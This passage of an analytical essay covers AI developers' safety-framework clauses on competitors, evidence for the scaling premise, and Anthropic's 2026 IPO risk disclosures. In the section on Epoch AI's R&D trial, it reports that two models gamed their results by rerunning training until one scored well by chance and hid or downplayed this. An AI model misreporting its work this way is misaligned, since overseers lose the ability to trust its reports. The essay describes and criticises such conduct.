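| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
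| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a developer to delay in a close race with one careless competitor. That is a serious gap, because the 2013 Oxford model predicts that teams take the least care when the leaders are close. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't have to.

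If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and goes ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks, it must use its risk report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company.

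OpenAI's clause may have changed since 2025. The company had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, and by September 2026 it had rated Astra Critical for cyber operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for models covered by European law, says the company will keep using and revising the Preparedness Framework.

According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. Their comments were about speed and don't establish whether Google DeepMind's framework lets the company weaken safeguards because of a rival.

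### Treating rivals' behaviour as fixed

Under their safety rules, OpenAI and Anthropic observe rivals' conduct and respond to it, but neither company's rules explicitly require it to estimate how its own releases change that conduct. Anthropic's marginal risk analysis, for example, compares the risks from its models with those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But some of those risks may be avoidable. If a rival shortened its tests to keep up with Claude, Anthropic would have helped create the risk it was using to justify its own decision.

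OpenAI could interpret its clause more broadly. A careful reading of the "overall risk" condition would include a rival's response, because a relaxation that leads the rival to relax too would increase that risk. OpenAI doesn't say in the framework whether it reads the condition that way.

The burden of proof also differs between the two companies. OpenAI starts with strong safeguards and needs firm evidence about a rival before it can weaken them. Anthropic used to work similarly, but Williams and Freund point out that it now starts from a lower level and adopts stronger measures if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Because developers often know little about one another's safeguards, OpenAI's rule keeps precautions in place, while Anthropic's stronger precautions may never become mandatory. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a commitment applies.

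### An example with two companies

Suppose companies A and B both require safeguards that score 80 out of 100, but each may lower its standard to match a rival whose safeguards score lower. A releases a model whose safeguards it scores at 80. Six of those points are for checking customers' identities, which B thinks is useless, so B scores the safeguards at 74 and lowers its own standard to match.

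B's 74 includes six points for a monitoring system that A doesn't trust, so A scores B at 68 and relaxes its own standard to match. B gives A no credit for its identity checks, scores A at 62, and relaxes again. The standard has fallen from 80 to 62 in three steps, although each company believes it has only matched the other. This required no bad faith, and A's original release met its own standard.

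OpenAI's conditions might stop this slide, depending on how the companies apply them:

- **A floor on safeguards.** Suppose each company must stay one point above its rival. If they still do their own scoring, B relaxes to 75, A to 70 and B to 65, so the slide is only slightly slower. If an outside evaluator scores both companies, it stops almost immediately. Either A's model really scores 80 and B has no reason to relax, or it scores 74 and B can drop only to 75. A then faces a more careful rival and can't relax in response.
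- **No meaningful rise in overall risk.** Suppose each relaxation adds 4% to the overall risk, and the companies ignore any increase below 5%. If they measure each step from the one before, every step passes, and five of them raise the risk by 22%. If they measure from the level before anyone relaxed, the second step takes the increase to about 8% and fails. If B also counts A's likely response before acting, even B's first step fails.
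- **Public notice.** An announcement gives A a chance to dispute B's scoring, and gives customers and governments a chance to object. But it also tells A that B has relaxed, which is the evidence A needs to invoke its own clause. Notice helps most if it comes well before the change, and OpenAI doesn't promise that.

Safety standards may not recover even after developers stop lowering them. OpenAI's clause doesn't require the company to restore its safeguards if the rival later strengthens its own, so a brief lapse by one developer could leave both with lower standards.

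Two companies with Anthropic's current rules would have a different problem, because neither would have to strengthen its safeguards first. Suppose both have safeguards that score 60, and each will move to 80 once it has strong evidence that the other has done so. Neither has a reason to relax further, but they could stay at 60 indefinitely, even if both would prefer 80.

### Whether a lone company's restraint is futile

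These clauses are easiest to justify for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from A's model, B's safeguards will stop only those who don't know about A's model or can't access it. B would annoy its legitimate customers and lose business for little benefit. It might also lose money and influence it could have used for safety research.

The argument is much weaker for misalignment, where the danger is that a model itself pursues harmful goals, because a terrorist needs only one badly protected model, whereas every misaligned model is a separate hazard. If A carelessly trains a model that tries to escape its control, B adds to the danger by doing the same. OpenAI's clause applies to AI self-improvement as well as to weapons, so it would be better if OpenAI limited the exception to risks where someone could do the same harm with a rival's model.

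*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is the fullest defence of Anthropic's revision. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the revision, wrote it in a personal capacity. He argues that a pause by one developer alone would probably fail to persuade anyone, because there is a large "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the risk. More than nine months later, after considerable research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a pause on that basis would look like a false alarm.

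Karnofsky also believes the old commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop development, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models hadn't crossed them, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. This is a good argument for separating the measurement of risk from the decision about how to respond. But Anthropic could have dealt with the same problem by having outsiders measure the risk and keeping its promise to pause.

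Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the revision at first but warmed to it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had instead invoked its old escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They concluded that admitting the policy's limits was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't honour.

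Many people had taken that promise at face value. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. The footnote gives Anthropic a partial defence, since the policy had always allowed exceptions. But few readers judge a policy by a footnote, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

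People also disagree about what rivals would do if Anthropic paused. Karnofsky says some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity, while Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible warning that could have prompted collective action. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response, but only partly. Anthropic's policy relies on an assumption about how its rivals would respond, but the company has published no estimate of how much they would speed up or slow down.

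Karnofsky's view is also a problem for the new commitments. He does not regard the race as a coordination problem, and he doubts that it fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint. If some rivals don't want mutual restraint, a promise to be careful once every leading competitor is careful will rarely take effect.

Karnofsky did consider whether the revision itself would encourage rivals to race to the bottom. He thought it would do little harm, because no frontier company would have slowed down significantly under such a policy anyway, and he thought abandoning the commitment at the last moment would have sent a worse signal. Williams and Freund are more worried. They count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and fear that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding reports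 like Anthropic's. Anthropic could test this fairly easily by comparing those frameworks before and after February 2026 and asking any companies that weakened theirs why.

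## Tests of the premise that scaling leads to transformative AI

When OpenAI and Anthropic write exceptions for careless rivals into their safety rules, they assume that those rivals will keep getting closer to dangerous models. Much of this confidence comes from the scaling premise, the belief that adding computing power, data and training to current methods leads to transformative AI. If the premise is right, a developer mainly needs money, and a company that holds back loses its place to another.

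The premise combines three claims: that a model's error falls predictably with scale, that falling error brings broad abilities, and that those abilities transform research and the economy. AI companies have tested the first claim thoroughly. They have published much less about the other two, although there is little reason to race unless both are true.

### How error falls with scale

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers measure its error as "loss". In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains that loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39. At 50%, its loss would be 0.69.

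In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The authors included Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who all went on to co-found Anthropic. They trained models of many sizes and found that, if a developer divides its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, loss follows a simple formula:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is loss and C is compute. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. A company could therefore train small, cheap models to estimate how good an expensive one would be before paying for it.

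The paper also recommended that companies use extra compute mostly to make their models larger. Under this recommendation, a developer with ten times the compute would make its model about five and a half times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, was accordingly very large for the amount of text it was trained on.

DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022) found that this advice was wrong. After training more than 400 models, the researchers concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They thought OpenAI's team had erred partly because it used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how much a model changes at each step, for short and long training runs. This made small amounts of data look less useful than they were.

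DeepMind then checked its conclusion by training Chinchilla, a quarter of the size of its earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Training each model took about the same compute. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

DeepMind fitted this formula for loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain at any scale, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from having too small a model and too little data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the best use of ten times the compute is to multiply N and D by about 3.2 each.

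| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.993 | 0.303 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 |

Increasing Chinchilla's compute tenfold lowers its loss by 0.072, which is less than 4% of the total loss but 29% of the part that scale can remove. Another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.051. The 2020 formula gives a larger drop, partly because it doesn't include a minimum loss that scale can't remove.

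The gap between the first two rows is 0.056, so by dividing the same compute better between model size and data, DeepMind got nearly four fifths of the benefit of using ten times the compute. These figures are only illustrative, because Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that DeepMind's published formula fits DeepMind's own data poorly. Their corrected version still supports growing models and data together.

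AI companies rigorously tested a claim about scaling in public papers. OpenAI made a precise prediction, and DeepMind showed that part of it was wrong. Publishing also sped up the competition. A year later, Meta drew on DeepMind's result when it trained its fairly small LLaMA models on a great deal of text.

### The 2026 loss curves

Frontier developers became much more secretive after that, and OpenAI withheld even GPT-4's size. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) was therefore unusual in publishing the losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a measure that developers could share when setting safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the urgency of shared standards outweighed this. He therefore considered a possible effect on rivals,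 but didn't estimate its size.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the change comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

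Even if the bend is real, it doesn't test a scaling law, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the x-axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether loss fell because OpenAI used more compute or found better methods. Better methods probably explain a good part of the drop. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027.

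Anthropic answered within two weeks with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he had reservations about using it to set limits. Those reservations bear directly on whether falling loss brings broad abilities.

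### Does lower error bring broad abilities?

Amodei has long believed that scaling leads to transformative AI. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still held the hypothesis, which he described as the view that clever new techniques matter much less than compute, plenty of good and varied data, long training, and an objective that a model can keep improving at as it grows. Two such objectives are predicting text and earning rewards in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

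Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* applies this view to the near future. He writes that as developers add compute and training tasks, AI gets predictably better at nearly every cognitive skill they can measure. If this trend continues, he thinks AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. He says the trend isn't certain to continue, but that a decade of experience supports it.

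OpenAI once tested part of this premise in advance. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Both predictions were accurate. But this was a favourable case, because success at short programming problems is easy to check, and OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict.

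Anthropic's figures show that loss alone is a poor guide to ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but also a lower score (137 versus 149).

Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in three of four measures and traced it to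 reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length.

Someone who believes in scaling can fairly reply that reinforcement learning also improves with more compute, and that Amodei's memo allowed for it. This makes the premise more plausible but also harder to test. If a company counts every improvement in training as scaling, no improvement could show that something other than scale was responsible.

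According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent pace, or nearly three years at the pace before 2026. This forecast has a similar weakness in that it doesn't specify which capabilities should appear, so almost any impressive result could confirm it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

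### The sceptics before 2026

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models still generalise much worse than people. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

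Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, went further. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence, however big they became. He thought AI needed "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to found a company that would build them. Meta had spent that year hiring expensive researchers and planning enormous data centres for a superintelligence lab whose approach LeCun thought couldn't succeed. It does not appear to have published any test of who was right.

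Both men have a commercial interest in scale not being enough, since that would improve the prospects of a small lab with a new idea. But Amodei has at least as large an interest in the opposite view.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and *n* discs take at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models did well on small stacks but failed completely beyond a certain size. As the stacks approached that size, the models also began to reason less, although they had room to reason more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle barely helped.

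Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he had begun partly as a joke and which listed an AI model as co-author. It pointed out that 15 discs take 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write down, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models that failed to list every move could write a short program that did so. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the puzzles had solutions. But they still struggled at about eight discs, which take only 255 moves, so lack of room didn't fully explain their failures.

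Apple found that the models were weak at carrying out long procedures by hand, but it didn't show that they couldn't reason or that larger models would fail in the same way.

A survey also found scepticism about scaling. It was part of a report on the future of AI research published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This was useful evidence against the impression that experts agreed with the companies, but the survey only measured opinions. It is also unclear whether respondents counted reasoning models, which were only a few months old, as a current approach.

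### The results of 2026

Many sceptical forecasts turned out to be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and AI settled the Riemann hypothesis a month later. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. These results show that such models can sustain a long chain of reasoning, contrary to one reading of Apple's puzzles.

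Sutskever's view fits these results better, because he expected improvement to continue. The AAAI respondents were asked about AGI, which requires more than ability in mathematics and programming. But a sceptic who thinks something important is missing now has to explain how these results were possible without it.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the gap is growing between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof with certainty, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from every result. No such checker exists for judging whether a research question is worth asking or a surprising finding is real.

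*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes shadow evaluations, in which AI agents receive the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and that paper's authors judge the result. In both cases tried, the agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected their work. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge harshly when they have just answered the same question themselves. Still, this test is much closer to real research than a benchmark is.

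Epoch AI tried something similar with a more objective score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

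Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that violated the spirit of the task. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

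Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, despite reasoning that this would make the results misleadingly high. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. A company that let such models do its research would need people to check everything they reported.

Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up, and neither model matched the original. This suggests that the models had trouble both thinking of good ideas and carrying them out.

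The trial doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks, because the models had a clear score to improve. It may differ from mathematics in the quality of the feedback. A proof checker returns a result almost immediately and without random error, whereas each training experiment costs money and produces a noisy result. If that is the obstacle, more compute would help directly by letting a company run more experiments.

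The comparison is also harsh, because the human method is a published success and nobody counted the teams that spent as much compute and found nothing. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier. Their result is good evidence that AI couldn't do this kind of research alone in October 2026, but it is little evidence about whether more scale would fix that.

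### From abilities to a changed economy

Very capable models might still change research and the economy slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but spread slowly. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it.

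Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where clinical trials may hold up new drugs more than discovery does. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the total would fall only from twelve years to eight. Kapoor and colleagues add that people can also redesign how they test drugs, but that takes institutional reform as well as a better model.

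High scores don't guarantee that a model can do an ordinary job, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Amodei accepts in his January essay that businesses adopt technology slowly, so he expected disruption to half of entry-level white-collar jobs to take one to five years, even though he thought AI that can do most jobs could arrive sooner. He also expects AI to speed up its own development, which could happen inside one company without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. That possibility is the best argument for transformation despite slow adoption, and it makes AI research the most important place to test the premise.

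Companies publish some evidence on whether scaling leads to transformative AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Such evidence describes what today's models do and doesn't show what ten times the compute would add.

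### Why matching rivals looks compulsory

If scale decides who builds transformative AI, a company that spends less than its rivals will lose. Investors hear versions of this argument, and it also supports the view that restraint is futile. In his January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because the formula for building it was so simple. He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would, nearly as fast. By the autumn he was calling for a coordinated slowdown, so he no longer thought the simple formula ruled one out.

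Scaling laws alone don't force companies to spend. By DeepMind's formula, a model trained with half of Chinchilla's compute would have a loss only 1.4% higher. Anthropic said in 2023 that the compute in the largest training runs had been growing tenfold a year. If that continues, a company with half the compute of the leader would be less than four months behind. Whether those four months are worth billions of dollars depends on how much more capable the lower loss makes a model, and on how much a company gains by having that capability first.

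Better methods can also substitute for spending, as Chinchilla showed. More recently, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quoted McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 operations to train. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $140 million. By comparison, Anthropic's deals for computing power total about $500 billion.

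The comparison is imperfect because those deals cover several years, and Anthropic also needs chips to serve customers and run the experiments that lead to better methods. Still, it suggests that a rival could match a particular Claude model without matching Anthropic's total spending. A rival that sees only the $500 billion figure may think it has to spend as much, and order more chips than it needs.

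Sutskever suggested that companies also find the premise attractive because scaling is a low-risk investment. A company that buys more compute knows it will get a better model, while research may produce nothing. Scaling is also easier to defend to a board, because a chief executive who matches a rival's data centres and still falls behind has made the same bet as everyone else.

### What a critical test would look like

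A company could test the premise by training two models with the same methods, giving one of them ten times the compute in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The difference between them would show what scale adds. The company could then compare the smaller model with a third, trained with the same amount of compute but the methods of a year earlier, to measure what better methods add, which can't be separated from the effect of scale in OpenAI's loss chart.

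The company would have to write down its predictions first, for open-ended work as well as for loss. Outsiders could choose the tasks, perhaps by collecting 40 unpublished research questions and asking the researchers who wrote them to judge the answers without knowing which model produced each one. To avoid testing only what AI is already good at, they could draw on Epoch AI's list, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each.

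Suppose the small model produces acceptable work on four of the 40 questions, and the company predicts that the large one will do so on 16. If the large model manages only five, even though its loss falls exactly as predicted, then lower error has not produced the ability that matters most to the premise. A result of 16 would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view. To test the effect on research itself, the company could give each model to similar teams for several months and compare how many of their findings other researchers could reproduce.

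None of this would cost much by the standards of the industry. The small models would each need a tenth of the large one's compute, and developers already train small models to predict how large ones will turn out. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid accelerating other developers. A clear demonstration that scale works would be even more useful to rivals, because it would be evidence that their next data centre was worth buying.

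An outside evaluator could partly avoid this problem by publishing only the predictions and whether they came true, and keeping the methods secret. Results that supported scaling would still encourage rivals to spend more, while disappointing results would give them a reason to spend less. The company could tie its own spending to the test by stating beforehand which chip orders it would cancel if the large model fell short.

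## What companies tell investors about the race

A developer that needs investors to pay for more chips may describe the race differently to them than to the public. In the spring of 2023, reporters obtained the pitch deck Anthropic was using to raise money. In it, Anthropic said it planned to train a model with about 10^25 operations and predicted that such models could begin to "automate large portions of the economy." It also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

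Anthropic's forecast was that the leaders of 2026 would stay ahead for good, so 2027 would be too late for a new investor or a rival. That same spring, in its *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. Someone could sincerely hold both positions, because if the lead will be permanent, it matters a great deal that one of the leaders is careful. But investors in OpenAI or Google could use the same forecast as a reason to spend more on their own company. In 2019, Askell and colleagues had warned that companies will be tempted to neglect safety if coming first is a real advantage, and Anthropic was now telling investors that the advantage would be permanent.

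It is slightly too early to judge the forecast, since the "subsequent cycles" start in 2027. But a lead that nobody can close should be visible by now, and the leads of 2026 were short. In June, Axios put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), but said the lead could be "fleeting". Within months, Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), because people disliked several of its Claude Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The training run Anthropic was raising money for has also become cheap. It would now cost about $14 million, at the chip speed and price that put a run of 10^26 operations at about $140 million.

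Anthropic did write "companies" in the plural, which allows for more than one leader. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, points out that the cloud business supports three large competitors, and expects AI to support several because it also needs so much capital. On this view, the leaders can get far ahead of everyone else while staying close to one another. That would be worse for an investor hoping to own the only winner, and it would leave each leader with rivals to race against.

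### The 2026 filing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American companies file this registration statement before an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and lists "risk factors" that could cost investors money.

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's, according to figures in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. They fill 93 of 335 pages. The risk factors for SpaceX, which went public in June, fill 38 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

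Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." Claude models write much of Anthropic's code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect it. Anthropic adds that a catastrophe might cost more than the insurance industry could cover.

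Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of IPOs, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". Mills is comparing them with the filings of ordinary companies, which don't warn investors about the end of humanity, and Mowshowitz with the size of the danger. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. At those odds, extinction would matter far more than any other risk factor, but by Mowshowitz's account Anthropic mentions it only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem.

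### What Anthropic wrote about competition

Anthropic tells investors in the filing that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. It adds, in a passage Mills quotes, that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

Anthropic plans to stay ahead by using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz identifies this recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core of the business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. In 2023, Anthropic told investors that the leaders would become impossible to catch. Three years later, as one of the leaders, it told them that it could still be left behind. The type of document partly explains the change, because companies write pitch decks to attract money and lists of risk factors partly to protect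 themselves from lawsuits. But in both documents, the company that wins the next round of competition gains an enormous advantage.

Anthropic also doesn't intend to slow down alone. In Mowshowitz's reading, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but the rest of its pacing plan depends on the whole industry taking part. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that Anthropic would support a pause if well-funded labs in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions."

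This is understandable if a company expects its rivals to keep going whatever it does. But in Gan's model, rivals respond to one lab's restraint if the prize for winning is large enough, which is a reason to doubt that expectation. The more Anthropic stands to lose by coming second, the closer it is to the point where its restraint would have some effect.

In the S-1, Anthropic treats competition as an outside pressure. OpenAI or Google could use most of these passages after changing the names. If each company has to close the loop because the others might do it first, each company's plan is part of the reason for the others' plans. Zarkesh makes a similar complaint about Anthropic.

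### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

In rough terms, securities law requires a company to describe what could make its shares a bad investment. The company has to disclose its effect on other companies only if that effect could in turn hurt its own shareholders.

Suppose a new Claude model leads a rival to cut its safety testing from eight weeks to two. If nothing goes wrong, Anthropic's shareholders lose nothing, and the company has nothing to report. If the rival's model causes a disaster, governments may restrict the whole industry, which would hurt Anthropic too. Anthropic does warn investors about "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" even if its own models do no harm. From this warning, a reader would learn that a rival's accident could damage Anthropic, but not whether Anthropic had helped to cause it. If the new Claude model instead drove the rival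 out of business, Anthropic's shareholders would benefit.

The State of AI, a small news site, predicted in September that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. This was largely correct. Anthropic does refer to existential risk directly, but the consequences it lists for models developing faster than safety measures are safety incidents, "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", and damage to its business.

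Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing leaves out most of the people AI could harm. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, after which investors needed to know what could go wrong for them. He writes that Anthropic describes those risks with "unusual zeal" but counts harms only if they might become costs to the company. For example, the filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the loss of skills that can follow.

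Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to people other than investors. It could draw on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. The register's examples include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and Kenyan workers who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. The proposal has some basis in Anthropic's legal form, a Delaware public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its cover that such a company must also weigh "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Delaware law also requires the company to report periodically on how it has served those people. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

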